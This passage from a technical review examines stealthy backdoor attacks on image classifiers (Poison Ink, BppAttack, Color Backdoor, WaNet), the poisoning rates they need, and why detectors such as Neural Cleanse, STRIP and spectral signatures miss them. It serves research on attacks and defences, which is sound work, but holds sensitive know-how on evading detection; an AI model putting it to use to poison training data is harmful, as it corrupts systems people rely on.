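Zhang and colleagues replaced the coloured outline with one fixed picture for all images, hidden by the same kind of injection network. The attack success rate on CIFAR-10 dropped to 13.4%, slightly above the rate for a trigger with no effect. They report that ISSBA, whose encoder hides a string without using outlines, also failed on CIFAR-10.

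This supports the choice of edges, but the replacement was neither an outline nor fitted to the picture, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered. A pattern that follows some other property of the image might work as well. *SATBA* (2023) describes such an attack. It uses a similar pair of networks to inject and extract the trigger, but takes the trigger from spatial attention, a map of the regions to which a network responds strongly. *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (2022) also combines an embedding network, a recovery network and a discriminator, but draws its triggers from a prepared set instead of the image's edges.

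The hidden change also extends beyond the edges, evidently because the injection network spreads part of it into the surrounding pixels. In another test, Zhang and colleagues ran the Sobel filter on triggered CIFAR-10 images and replaced the edge areas with the same areas of the clean originals. This should have removed a trigger confined to the edges, but the ASR was still 66.4%. A real defender doesn't have the originals, and filling the edge areas with a uniform grey instead reduced the ASR only to 57.3% while lowering clean accuracy to 61.0%.

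The random distortions made the attack much more robust. When Zhang and colleagues trained the injection network without them, resizing the triggered images reduced the ASR from 99.95% to 43.7%. Removing the discriminator had a much smaller effect, lowering the PSNR on CIFAR-10 from 43.0 dB to 41.2 dB. Training with the discriminator but without the penalty on the size of the changes produced badly distorted images, with a PSNR of 8.2 dB.

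### The poisoning rate and unfamiliar distortions

In *Color Backdoor*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2023) say that Poison Ink needs a much higher poisoning rate than their own attack (10% instead of 5% or less) and that it doesn't withstand distortions its designers hadn't considered. They repeat both objections in a longer journal version, *Rethinking the Design of Backdoor Triggers and Adversarial Perturbations*, but don't test Poison Ink in either paper.

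The first objection is wrong because the attack needs a lower poisoning rate than Zhang and colleagues used by default. On CIFAR-10, Poison Ink's average ASR over the transformations was 94.2% with 3% of the training set poisoned, slightly higher than with 10%. At 1%, it was only 10.5%, which means the network had not learned the trigger. The attack therefore needs somewhere between 500 and 1,500 poisoned images. More visible triggers needed fewer, and Chen and colleagues' blended pattern still reached 84.8% at 1%. WaNet and FTrojan also failed at that rate, with about 11% each.

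Zhang and colleagues found that the attack success rate at a 1% poisoning rate rose above 90% if the attacker controlled the training and put poisoned images into every batch (the small group of images a network processes before each weight update). An attacker who controls only the data can't do this and would have to poison more images. Even at a 3% poisoning rate, about a fifth of the images under the target label would be mislabelled.

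The evidence on the second objection is mixed. Zhang and colleagues added noise to triggered images and, separately, blurred them. They list neither among the distortions used to train the injection network.

| Change to the test image | Clean accuracy, ImageNet | ASR, ImageNet | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | ASR, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6% | 98.5% | 92.9% | 99.9% |
| Noise | 56.3% | 88.4% | 55.2% | 89.5% |
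| Blur | 73.8% | 90.4% | 52.5% | 40.6% |

Blurring cut the attack's success by more than half on CIFAR-10 but only slightly on ImageNet, where a blur of 3×3 pixels affects a much smaller part of each object. On CIFAR-10, blurring also lowered accuracy on clean images by 40 percentage points.

The high ASR under noise may overstate how well the trigger survives. The noise changed a typical colour value by about 25 steps out of 255, over ten times as much as the trigger did, and made the network misclassify nearly half of the ordinary CIFAR-10 images. If the network gave many of those misclassified images the target label, the ASR would be high even if the network could no longer detect the trigger. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often noisy images without a trigger got that label.

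The problem is clearer in another of their tests, where they passed the images through a filter designed to remove adversarial perturbations. Clean accuracy fell to 11.5%, while the ASR was 77.8%. They take this as a sign that the attack still works, but the result is weak evidence about the trigger, because a network that labelled every image "plane", the target here, would have 10% accuracy and a 100% ASR.

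No published test of Poison Ink covers JPEG compression, the distortion most likely to affect images on the web. When Jiang and colleagues compressed triggered CIFAR-10 images with JPEG at a quality setting of 75%, all eight older attacks in their comparison fell below an ASR of 50%. Poison Ink's faint tint on thin outlines looks especially vulnerable, because JPEG discards fine detail and usually stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness.

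## Shifting an image's colours, 2019–2025

Poison Ink tints only the outlines in an image, while other attacks change the colours of the whole picture. These changes are often much larger than faint noise, but a viewer can mistake them for the effect of evening light, a cheap camera or a photo app.

### Photo filters

In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) used two Instagram filters as triggers. The Nashville filter makes a picture yellowish and raises its contrast, so it looks like a photograph from the 1980s. The Gotham filter makes a picture black and white, with strong contrast and a hint of blue. The attack success rate reached 99%, and accuracy on ordinary images did not fall. The team, most of whom had worked on the Trojaning attack two years earlier, made these backdoors to test a new detection method.

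A filter applies the same rule to every image but changes each pixel by a different amount. Suppose the rule raises contrast by moving every value away from middle grey:

$$\tilde x = 0.5 + 1.2\,(x-0.5).$$

The filter leaves a pixel at 0.5 unchanged, raises one at 0.9 to 0.98, and lowers one at 0.2 to 0.14. It therefore brightens a snowy field and darkens a coal heap, so it adds no single fixed pattern, which is what methods such as Neural Cleanse look for.

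The experiment with computer science students showed that a filter of this kind is easy to see next to the original image but much harder to notice without it. In *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020) also thought the newer detection algorithms could catch simple filters. Their own attack used an image generator to change the picture's style.

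### Fewer colour levels

The trigger in *BppAttack* reduces each colour value from eight bits, or 256 levels, to *d* bits by rounding it to the nearest level that remains:

$$T(x)=\frac{255}{2^d-1}\;\text{round}\!\left(\frac{(2^d-1)\,x}{255}\right).$$

The default is five bits, or 32 levels about 8 apart, so a value of 142 becomes 140 and 146 becomes 148. Rounding alone changes a value by at most about 4. If the rounding errors are evenly spread, the PSNR is about 41 dB, close to Poison Ink's 43 dB on CIFAR-10.

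Rounding can turn a smooth sky into visible bands, so the attack uses dithering, an old printing and display technique that passes each pixel's rounding error to its neighbours. In an even area with a value of 142, roughly three quarters of the pixels become 140 and the rest become 148. The average is still 142, and the eye blends the pixels together.

BppAttack tested this on 40 people who had first been taught how the attacks worked. For each attack, the participants judged 25 triggered traffic signs mixed with the 25 originals. They took 50.7% of BppAttack's images for originals and flagged 48.1% of the originals as triggered, which is no better than guessing. The corresponding figures were 42.0% and 21.8% for WaNet and 4.2% and 5.9% for a pasted patch. However, the signs were only 32 pixels wide, so the test doesn't show whether people would notice the dithering in a large photograph.

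Such small changes are also hard for a network to learn, and *BppAttack* assumes an attacker who controls the training. The attacker uses contrastive learning, which gives images with the same label similar features and images with different labels different ones. The attacker also trains the network on adversarial examples, which are clean images altered to push them towards the target label, to teach it what not to treat as the trigger. WaNet's noise mode has much the same purpose.

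On digits, traffic signs, faces and CIFAR-10, BppAttack's ASR was at least 99.8%, and clean accuracy stayed within 0.4 percentage points of a clean network's. The attack worked with up to six bits per colour, but the ASR fell at seven bits, where neighbouring levels are only 2 steps apart. Unlike ISSBA, BppAttack needs no encoder. ISSBA's encoder took 450 minutes to train on 200 ImageNet classes, while BppAttack added 78 minutes to the victim network's training on the same images.

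The trigger leaves an obvious numerical trace. A triggered image contains at most 32 different values per colour, always from the same list, while an ordinary image can use all 256. The designers suggest that checking colour depth could detect the attack. Resizing or compressing the image would fill in the missing values and hide this trace, but tests by Li, Chen and Chen showed that compression also weakens the trigger.

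### Filters in front of a camera

A camera produces its own pixel values, so an attacker can't add BppAttack's rounding to a physical scene. Coloured light is much easier for a camera to capture. In *Kaleidoscope*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2023) therefore designed a filter for the red, green and blue channels. They fitted the filter to the network and added two constraints to the loss that make the filtered images look more natural and less distorted. In physical tests with different lighting and camera angles, the ASR was above 84%.

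### One shift for every pixel

Color Backdoor, the 2023 attack by Jiang and colleagues, uses an even simpler change. If *p* holds the three colour values of a pixel and *t* is a list of three numbers, then

$$p' = p + t$$

for every pixel in every triggered image. In red, green and blue, *t* = (0.05, 0, −0.05) makes the whole picture slightly warmer. The attacker needs to control only the data and gives the poisoned images the target label, so this is dirty-label poisoning.

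The three numbers can also describe the pixel in another colour space. In LUV, which the main experiments use, the first number is lightness and the other two describe the colour. A constant shift in LUV isn't exactly constant in red, green and blue, because the conversion isn't linear. *Appendix for Color Backdoor* (2023) compares six colour spaces. On CIFAR-10, the ASR ranged from 90.3% for red, green and blue to 99.2% for XYZ, with 97.6% for LUV.

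A large tint is easy to learn but looks unnatural, while a small one may be too weak to learn. Fully training a network on each candidate tint would take far too long, so Jiang and colleagues train a surrogate for five passes and compare tints by its loss on the poisoned images. A low loss means that the surrogate is learning the tint quickly.

They search for the best tint with particle swarm optimisation, which moves many candidates through the space of possible tints at once. The method records the best tint that each candidate has tried, *t*_own, and the best that any candidate has tried, *t*_all. In each round, it updates the candidate's velocity *v* and then its position:

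$$v \leftarrow \omega v + c_1 r_1\,(t_{\text{own}}-t) + c_2 r_2\,(t_{\text{all}}-t), \qquad t \leftarrow t+v .$$

The first term continues the previous movement, and the other two pull the candidate towards the best tints so far. The random numbers *r*₁ and *r*₂ vary the strength of each pull, and ω, *c*₁ and *c*₂ are constants. The search needs no gradients and no knowledge of the victim's network.

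To keep the images natural, Jiang and colleagues add a penalty whenever the average image quality falls outside a limit:

$$O(t)=\sum_x L\big(f_s(x+t),\,y_t\big) + w_1\max(0,\,20-\text{PSNR}) + w_2\max(0,\,0.9-\text{SSIM}) + w_3\max(0,\,\text{LPIPS}-0.02).$$

Here *f*ₛ is the surrogate, *y*ₜ is the target label, and the weights *w* balance the three penalties. The search looks for a tint with a low value of *O*. Any tint within the limits ranks above any tint outside them, however well the latter works. (The appendix prints the PSNR and SSIM limits the wrong way round, but the tables in the journal version have them in this order.)

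A limit of 20 dB is loose, allowing a typical colour value to change by 0.1, or about 25 steps out of 255. Even the openly blended pattern that Tajalli and colleagues tested would meet it. A tint also lowers SSIM only slightly, except in dark pictures. Jiang and colleagues report in the journal version that the ASR on ImageNet fell from 98.2% to 90.7% under stricter limits of 24 dB, 0.92 and 0.016.

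The swarm search improves the attack less than its complexity suggests. On CIFAR-10, a randomly chosen tint had an ASR of 92.0%, compared with 97.6% for the swarm's tint. The gap was larger on CIFAR-100 (83.5% and 96.3%) and ImageNet (87.1% and 98.2%). A grid search did slightly better than the swarm on three of the four datasets, but took 5.3 hours on CIFAR-10 instead of 1.8.

### How much poison a tint needs

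The table shows the results for different poisoning rates with the LUV tint.

| Poisoning rate | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | ASR, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, traffic signs | ASR, traffic signs | Clean accuracy, ImageNet | ASR, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1% | – | 93.3% | – | 71.7% | – |
| 3% | 89.9% | 93.8% | 93.2% | 95.0% | 70.3% | 96.4% |
| 5% | 89.8% | 97.6% | 93.4% | 99.7% | 69.1% | 98.2% |
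| 8% | 89.5% | 98.5% | 91.6% | 99.4% | 68.8% | 99.0% |
| 10% | 87.6% | 99.0% | 87.6% | 99.9% | 66.5% | 99.2% |

Raising the share of poisoned training images from 3% to 10% adds only a few percentage points to the attack success rate and lowers clean accuracy by two to six points. Jiang and colleagues therefore use 5%. Clean accuracy may fall because some ordinary photographs have a tint similar to the trigger's, so a network that has learned the tint too well gives them the target label. Jiang and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

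A 5% poisoning rate is also much easier to spot on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, because it puts about 65,000 poisoned images under a label that normally has 1,300. Anyone who counted the images in each class would notice, without having to look at them.

It is unclear how a network recognises the tint, since ordinary photographs vary so much in colour that a sunset photograph is redder than most pictures with a reddish tint. The network may learn to detect a constant shift that colours the whole picture, including shadows and grey surfaces, which are nearly neutral in most photographs. Jiang and colleagues used LIME, a tool that estimates which parts of a picture matter for a prediction. In their example, the network relied on the object in the clean image but on the whole picture in the tinted one. This fits the idea of a global trigger, but it is only one example.

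### Why a tint escapes notice

People recognise a bird mainly by its shape, which a uniform colour shift doesn't change. The shift also preserves the difference between any two pixels, and does so exactly if it is applied to red, green and blue values and no value is clipped at its minimum or maximum. A tint doesn't add a border as a patch does, or roughen smooth areas as noise does.

Someone who sees only the tinted picture would have to know what colours the scene had when it was photographed to notice the shift. A white wall looks yellowish under a lamp and bluish in the shade, and cameras correct for this to different degrees. A viewer who also has the original can compare the same wall in both pictures and see the shift at once. The direction of the shift probably matters too, since, as Wu and colleagues point out, the retina has fewer receptors for blue light than for red or green.

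The evidence that people overlook this tint is weak, however. Jiang and colleagues rely on sample pictures and the three similarity limits, and did not run an inspection test like the one in *BppAttack*. The student experiment with a photo filter supports their claim only indirectly. A tint that looks unremarkable in one picture may also arouse suspicion when a third of the pictures under a label share it, as may Refool's reflections.

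### Flips, shrinking and JPEG

Jiang and colleagues compared their tint with eight older attacks on CIFAR-10 after three kinds of image processing, and the table gives the ASR. DeepSweep retrains the network briefly on altered images and also alters the test images. ShrinkPad is the shrinking and padding described earlier, here by 2 pixels. The third test saves each image as a JPEG at 75% quality. The L0 and L2 noise triggers are the neuron-based designs of 2019.

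| Attack | No processing | DeepSweep | ShrinkPad | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 99.98% | 54.6% | 75.2% | 41.6% |
| Blended pattern | 96.0% | 53.2% | 17.3% | 16.7% |
| Input-aware | 98.8% | 42.0% | 32.7% | 49.7% |
| WaNet | 96.1% | 45.7% | 57.1% | 13.1% |
| Refool | 92.5% | 86.4% | 93.5% | 44.6% |
| L0 noise | 77.6% | 19.9% | 43.3% | 35.1% |
| L2 noise | 99.9% | 15.7% | 12.2% | 9.2% |
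| Photo filter | 99.1% | 85.6% | 92.6% | 23.2% |
| Color Backdoor | 97.6% | 87.6% | 93.6% | 96.9% |

The tint's advantage comes almost entirely from the JPEG test, because Refool and the photo filter did nearly as well under DeepSweep and ShrinkPad. On ordinary images, the accuracy of the network with the tint backdoor fell from 89.8% to 85.5% with DeepSweep, 86.2% with ShrinkPad and 81.8% with JPEG. A defender who used JPEG would lose eight percentage points of accuracy and hardly affect the tint.

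The results for the other attacks depend strongly on the dataset. *Appendix for Color Backdoor* reports that, on traffic signs, the pasted patch had an ASR of 93.4% after JPEG compression and Refool had 87.9%. WaNet's ASR after ShrinkPad was 99.1% on the signs but only 15.8% on CIFAR-100. The tint's ASR stayed above 80% in every test on all three datasets, and after JPEG compression it was 99.1% on the signs and 95.4% on CIFAR-100.

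A short calculation explains why a uniform shift survives. Blurring and shrinking replace each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, with weights *a* that add up to 1. If every neighbour has the same shift,

$$\sum_k a_k\,(p_k+t) = \sum_k a_k\,p_k + t ,$$

so the averaged pixel has it too. For a faint checkerboard, the positive and negative changes would cancel out. Flipping and cropping move or remove pixels without changing their colours.

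JPEG rounds a set of coefficients for each block of 8×8 pixels, and a uniform shift changes only the coefficient for the block's average. On the 0–255 scale, a shift of 10 changes this coefficient by 80. At a quality of 75%, the usual rounding step for the average brightness is 8, so rounding alters the coefficient by at most 4, which changes each pixel by at most 0.5. The rounding step for the finest detail is about 50, so JPEG deletes a fine-grained change if its coefficient is below 25. Storing colour at a lower resolution doesn't affect a uniform tint.

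This doesn't explain why the photo filter dropped to 23.2%, since a filter also changes colours across the whole picture. Jiang and colleagues argue that their search picks a tint that a network learns well, whereas the filter is fixed. They did not test a randomly chosen tint after compression, which would have shown how much of the robustness comes from the search. Perhaps the network had learned some fine detail that the filter's contrast adjustment creates, and compression removed it.

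The attack can also work when the tint is added physically, as the photograph is taken. Jiang and colleagues put three coloured lenses in front of a camera aimed at a stop sign and report attack success rates of 96.3% to 98.7%. In another test, light from a phone triggered the backdoor in an ImageNet network, with an attack success rate above 98%. They don't say how many photographs they took, so these figures are hard to compare with the digital results.

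### Defences that change colours

None of the processing in the comparison specifically targets colour. Jiang and colleagues report that the tint also gets past Neural Cleanse, STRIP, Grad-CAM and spectral signatures, none of which deals with colour either. They therefore tested defences designed to counter their own attack, in the conference paper and more fully in the journal version. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 with the LUV tint.

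| Defence | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8% | 97.6% |
| Random colour shift of up to 0.1 | 81.8% | 83.1% |
| Random colour shift of up to 0.2 | 72.6% | 64.2% |
| Hue and saturation varied in training | 88.2% | 91.1% |
| 4 bits per colour | 85.5% | 97.1% |
| 2 bits per colour | 38.6% | 95.3% |
| Greyscale, then recolouring learned from the poisoned data | 85.4% | 7.3% |
| Greyscale, then recolouring learned from clean CIFAR-10 | 87.5% | 4.2% |
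| Greyscale, then recolouring learned from other photographs | 76.1% | 5.8% |

A random shift *r* at test time turns the triggered pixel into *p* + *t* + *r*, which removes the trigger only if *r* is close to −*t*. If all three numbers in *t* are sizeable, the random shift has the opposite sign in all three only one time in eight. In 50 repetitions by Jiang and colleagues, the ASR dropped sharply in some cases and rose in others. Larger shifts work better on average but also make the network misclassify more ordinary images. On CIFAR-100, the journal version lists a clean accuracy of 75.1% and an ASR of 56.1% for the smallest shift. The two columns are probably swapped, because the same network had a clean accuracy of only 65.9% without a defence.

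A deterministic defence would be to subtract each image's average colour before training and testing. This cancels a tint *t* added to the red, green and blue values exactly, since (*p* + *t*) − (*p̄* + *t*) = *p* − *p̄*, where *p* is a pixel's original colour and *p̄* is the image's average. The network would lose some useful colour information, and a shift in LUV would not cancel completely. Jiang and colleagues do not test this defence.

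Varying the colours in training lowers clean accuracy by less than two percentage points but does not remove the backdoor. Jiang and colleagues changed hue and saturation by up to 30%. They explain that tinted and ordinary images still form two groups with different colours afterwards. The augmentation also left brightness unchanged, so the network could still learn any part of the shift that affects lightness. It worked best against a tint in HSV, a colour space built on hue and saturation, where the ASR fell from 94.3% to 81.6%. MixUp and StyleMix, two general methods that mix training images, did no better against the LUV tint, with ASRs of 96.8% and 91.9%.

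Reducing colour depth hardly affects the tint, because rounding rarely moves all the pixels back in the same direction. The figure for two bits is weak evidence, though, because at that depth the network misclassifies most ordinary images. The tests of Poison Ink under heavy distortion had the same problem. This defence could backfire against BppAttack, since reducing every image to five bits comes close to adding that attack's trigger.

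Greyscale conversion followed by recolouring was the only defence in these tests that stopped the attack. The defender removes all colour from each incoming image and uses a second network, DDColor, to predict plausible colours from the contents. The defender also varies colours while training the classifier so that it can handle imperfect predictions. Even when DDColor was trained on the poisoned dataset, the attack success rate was only 7.3%. Clean accuracy fell by 4.4 percentage points, compared with 2.3 when DDColor was trained on clean CIFAR-10 images.

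A defender who has neither dataset must use a recolouring network that learned from other pictures. This lowers accuracy by 13.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 15.6 on CIFAR-100, because the guessed colours match the classifier's training images less well. A customer who buys a finished classifier also can't vary the colours during its original training. Every incoming image must also pass through a second network.

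Converting an image to greyscale removes a tint's colour but keeps any change in overall brightness. The low ASR suggests that these networks relied mainly on colour, but an attacker can use brightness alone. Jiang and colleagues shifted only the brightness of MNIST images, which are already greyscale, and reached an ASR of 100%.

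## Why defences built for patches miss disguised triggers

The WaNet, Poison Ink and Color Backdoor papers all tested their own attacks against the detection methods of 2018 and 2019, and nearly every method missed the backdoor. Disguised triggers can be hard to counter for three reasons. A person looking at the images may see nothing wrong. A detection method may make a false assumption about the trigger, for example that it covers only a small part of the image. Or researchers may have tested a defence too little on such triggers to know whether it works.

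### What people notice

Nguyen and Tran tested whether people can see a warp. They picked 25 pictures of German traffic signs, made a triggered copy of each and mixed the copies with the originals. They explained to 40 people how the attack worked and asked them whether each of the 50 images was genuine. They did the same for four older attacks. The table shows how often the participants were wrong.

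| Attack | Triggered images taken for genuine | Genuine images taken for triggered | Wrong answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted patch | 8.7% | 6.1% | 7.4% |
| Blended pattern | 1.4% | 10.1% | 5.7% |
| SIG | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Refool | 2.3% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| WaNet | 38.6% | 17.4% | 28.0% |

The participants spotted almost all of Refool's reflections. A reflection has an innocent explanation, but this helps the attacker only if the reviewer hasn't heard of the attack.

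Participants often recognised WaNet's warp, although Nguyen and Tran describe the 38.6% error rate on warped images as not far from the 50% that guessing would give. Participants wrongly suspected only 17.4% of the genuine images, so the two error rates add up to 56%. For someone who couldn't tell the two kinds apart, they would add up to 100%, because that person would suspect the same share of both. The later test in the BppAttack paper gave a similar sum for WaNet (64%), but 99% for BppAttack itself. Two of the warped signs that people caught most often were a round one that was no longer quite round and one with a slightly curved edge. Traffic signs have standard shapes, so a warp should be harder to notice in a picture of a cat or a tree.

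In 2026, Xiang and colleagues ran a stricter test of their trigger, which is added while an image generator makes the picture. They told 20 people what backdoor triggers typically look like, then showed them groups of five images, with 200 groups from each of three datasets, and asked which image in each group was poisoned. The participants chose wrongly 80.8%, 80.4% and 79.5% of the time, close to the 80% expected from guessing. Because they had to pick one image from every group, they couldn't lower their error rate by calling most images genuine.

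These percentages are consistent with 4,000 answers per dataset, the number 20 people would give if each judged all 200 groups. With that many answers, chance alone would rarely move the rate by more than about 1.3 percentage points. But the result may not carry over to photographs. Xiang and colleagues say that generated images contain artefacts that make a trigger harder to identify.

### What correct labels add

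Someone reviewing a training set can check the labels as well as the images. WaNet, Poison Ink and Color Backdoor normally put wrong labels on most of their poisoned images. In a dirty-label attack on CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning rate, a third of the images under the target label show something else, so a reviewer who checks ten of them at random has a 98% chance of seeing at least one wrong label. With label-consistent poisoning, the reviewer could check every image in the class and find no wrong label.

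The loss filter of Turner and colleagues has the same limitation, since it looks for images whose labels have a low probability under a clean classifier. Some label-consistent attacks even raise that probability. Narcissus, for example, adds a perturbation that makes a classifier more confident in the target label, which is also the image's correct label. If this raises the label's probability from 0.8 to 0.99, the loss falls from 0.22 to 0.01, and the poisoned image moves towards the bottom of the filter's ranking.

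Correct labels on poisoned images help an attacker only if somebody inspects the training set. A customer who receives a network already trained with the WaNet backdoor never sees the mislabelled images, and the images that users later submit have no labels to check.

### A trigger that is not a small mask

Neural Cleanse searches for a small pasted pattern that makes the classifier give images of every class the same label. No pasted pattern can reproduce a warp, because a warp changes each pixel by an amount that depends on the image. A shift that darkens a pixel next to a dark object would brighten the same pixel next to a light one.

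The pasting formula can roughly imitate a tint, but only with a large mask. Suppose the tint adds 0.05 to red and subtracts 0.05 from blue. A mask with the value 0.1 everywhere and an orange pattern with red, green and blue values of 1, 0.5 and 0 would change a mid-grey pixel in just this way:

$$0.9 \times (0.5,\,0.5,\,0.5) + 0.1 \times (1,\,0.5,\,0) = (0.55,\,0.5,\,0.45).$$

On a 32×32 image, this mask has a size of 1,024 × 0.1, or about 102, while the mask for a 3×3 patch has a size of 9. In the earlier invented example, the masks for clean labels had sizes between 55 and 86. A mask of 102 would look unusually large, and Neural Cleanse flags only unusually small ones. The search might still find a smaller pattern that activates the backdoor, but for a tint, such a pattern may not exist.

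The reported results are consistent with this. WaNet's anomaly index stayed below the threshold of 2 on all four datasets that Nguyen and Tran used, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10 it was lower than a clean network's. For the target label "plane", the search produced a large, plane-shaped pattern similar to the one it found for a clean network, so it was adding features of the target class to the image instead of finding a shortcut. WaNet passes this test only when trained with its noise mode. Jiang and colleagues report that Color Backdoor's index was also below 2 and close to a clean network's.

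Poison Ink's index was below 2 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The Poison Ink paper also reports results for TABOR, a successor to Neural Cleanse that puts more constraints on the search. On the paper's ImageNet subset, TABOR gave the backdoored network an index of 2.3 and a clean network an index of 4.2. TABOR therefore rated the clean network as more suspicious, so its problem is not limited to this trigger.

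Neural Cleanse can sometimes detect a trigger that covers the whole image. It flagged the target label for Li and colleagues' faint L2 and L∞ noise in 2019. In *The Last Line of Defense*, a 2025 review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, Abad and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse and two newer detectors on ten backdoored networks. The detectors found patches and also successful backdoors made with AdvDoor, whose trigger covers the whole image, on different types of network. In earlier tests by AdvDoor's designers, however, most of the networks escaped detection.

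AdvDoor adds the same pattern to every image, so in principle a detector can reconstruct it. This doesn't fully explain the result, because Narcissus also uses one pattern for all images, and its successful backdoors escaped detection in the same tests.

### Mixing images and drawing heatmaps

STRIP lays other pictures over an incoming image and checks whether the network's predictions keep a low entropy, which would suggest a trigger. Nguyen and Tran explain that the overlay changes the contents of a warped image and breaks the warp. The added picture brings in unwarped edges, and the noise mode has trained the network to ignore inexact warps. Clean and triggered images therefore had similar entropies. Poison Ink's entropies also looked like those of a clean network, which is unsurprising for such a faint trigger.

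Jiang and colleagues likewise say that mixing destroys their tint, but the arithmetic is less clear. If *p* is a pixel's original colour, *t* the tint and *q* the colour of the same pixel in the added picture, averaging gives

$$\frac{(p+t)+q}{2} = \frac{p+q}{2} + \frac{t}{2}.$$

Half the tint remains after mixing, but it may be too weak for the network to recognise, particularly since the added picture's own colours can easily differ by more than *t*. A strong pattern can survive mixing even when it covers the whole image, as the Hello Kitty cartoon did in STRIP's tests. STRIP therefore misses these triggers because they are easily disturbed, not simply because they cover the whole image.

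SentiNet needs a heatmap that highlights a distinct region of the image, which it cuts out and pastes onto other pictures. When the evidence for the target label is spread across the image, there is no such region. Nguyen and Tran found that WaNet's heatmaps looked like those of clean networks. In Jiang and colleagues' examples, Grad-CAM marked the trigger region when the trigger was a pasted patch or a few strongly altered pixels. When the trigger was a tint, it marked the centre of the image, as it did for the original picture.

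This seems to conflict with their LIME example, in which the network relied on the whole tinted picture. If LIME's explanation is accurate, an explanation tool can show a difference, but not one that SentiNet could cut out. Both findings are based on only a few pictures.

Poison Ink used Grad-CAM to highlight a region of the image, as the existing defence Februus does, and replaced that region with the same part of the clean original. No real defender could repair the image so well, yet the ASR was still 98.8% on CIFAR-10 and 98.0% on ImageNet. The tint on the remaining outlines was evidently enough to trigger the backdoor.

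### Features and dormant neurons

Spectral signatures score each image by its position along the direction in which the features vary most. Nguyen and Tran found that the scores of 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images and 1,172 warped ones overlapped completely, and suggest that a few neurons dominate a network's response to a traditional trigger but not its response to a warp. Jiang and colleagues also found no clear separation between 5,000 clean images and 500 tinted ones, and offer much the same explanation.

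The overlap does not show that the features are the same, because the method compares them along only one direction. The guarantee that Tran and colleagues proved applies only if the averages of the two groups are far enough apart. For Nguyen and Tran's mixture of images, they must be about 5.6σ apart, where σ² is the upper limit on the variance of either group. For the mixture that Jiang and colleagues used, they must be about 8σ apart. Groups closer together could still be easy to separate along another direction. Abad and colleagues list WaNet as an attack that is well hidden in the images but not in the features.

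Activation clustering came closer to detecting Poison Ink than the attack's paper suggests. On CIFAR-10, the backdoored class, "plane", stood out with a higher silhouette score than the other classes. But the method then flagged only 0.02% of the poisoned images as poisoned, along with 98.4% of the clean ones, and the paper concludes that it can't find the poison. If both rates refer to images labelled "plane", the method separated the two groups almost perfectly but mistook the clean group for the poisoned one.

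The amount of poison could explain this mistake. At a poisoning rate of 10%, about 5,000 of the 9,500 images labelled "plane" are poisoned, but activation clustering relies on poison making up less than half of a class. At a rate of 3%, which is enough for Poison Ink to work, poisoned images would make up about a quarter of the class. Clustering might then identify them correctly, although nobody has published that test.

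Fine-Pruning first removes the neurons that clean images hardly activate. A network probably detects a warp or a tint with neurons that also respond to ordinary edges and colours, so clean images activate these neurons too. Nguyen and Tran found no stage of pruning at which the ASR was much lower than clean accuracy. Jiang and colleagues pruned until clean accuracy had fallen by more than 8%, and the ASR stayed above clean accuracy throughout. Poison Ink still had an ASR of 100% on CIFAR-10 at a pruning rate of 90%.

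However, all three teams describe only the pruning, not the retraining on clean images that completes the method. Their results therefore provide little evidence of how well the complete defence would have worked.

### Independent comparisons

Most of the evidence so far comes from researchers who wanted their own attack to escape detection. They chose the network, the dataset and the poisoning rate, and they generally used each detector with its published threshold instead of adapting it to the trigger. Jiang and colleagues, however, designed colour defences against their own tint.

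Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, compared attacks and defences under common conditions. They tested 12 attacks and 16 defences on four datasets, four types of network and five poisoning rates, for a total of 11,492 pairings. One of their measures, the defence effectiveness rate (DER), weighs the fall in ASR against the loss of clean accuracy:

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0,\,\text{fall in ASR}) - \max(0,\,\text{fall in clean accuracy}) + 1}{2}.$$

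A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts the ASR from 100% to 5% and lowers accuracy by two percentage points scores (0.95 − 0.02 + 1)/2 = 0.965.

With 5% of the training set poisoned, most defences scored well against the BadNets patch but poorly against the blended pattern of 2017 on all four datasets. Participants in Nguyen and Tran's inspection test missed only 1.4% of blended patterns, so a trigger can be obvious to people and still be hard for defences to remove. The faint L2 noise of 2019 is much harder to see, but Neural Cleanse flagged its target label. Researchers therefore can't rely on an inspection test to predict whether a trigger will escape a detector.

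The effect of the poisoning rate also depends on the defence. Under activation clustering and spectral signatures, the ASR mostly rose with the poisoning rate, and Wu, Chen and colleagues suggest that these filters miss more poisoned images when the data contains more of them. Under Neural Cleanse and Fine-Pruning, which in these tests both retrained the network on a small set of clean images, the ASR first rose and then fell sharply as the rate increased.

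To explain the fall, they looked at plain retraining on clean images, applied to the label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the backdoored network already classified 99% of the clean retraining images correctly, so retraining had few errors to correct and hardly changed the weights. At 10%, the network classified only 92% correctly, so retraining changed it more and weakened the backdoor. A defence tested at a single poisoning rate, as in most attack papers, can therefore look better or worse than it usually is.

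### Little testing on difficult cases

Developers of defences have mostly tested them on easy attacks. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, most of them from nine leading security and machine learning conferences between 2018 and 2025. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the full 1,000-class ImageNet. The review's conclusion says that 73% used *only* MNIST or CIFAR-10, but this fits poorly with its finding that most papers used three datasets. The most common test attacks were the BadNets patch and the blended pattern. Label-consistent attacks were rare, and only nine of the 183 papers reported any measure of how well hidden an attack was.

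Abad and colleagues' own tests of 15 defences confirmed that label-consistent poisoning is hard to defend against. On CIFAR-100, the two best defences cut the ASR of simpler triggers to 1% or less and kept clean accuracy between 60% and 70%. Against Narcissus, a label-consistent attack, the defences that lowered the ASR most also reduced clean accuracy to below 10%. The best compromise left an ASR of about 22% and a clean accuracy of about 53%.

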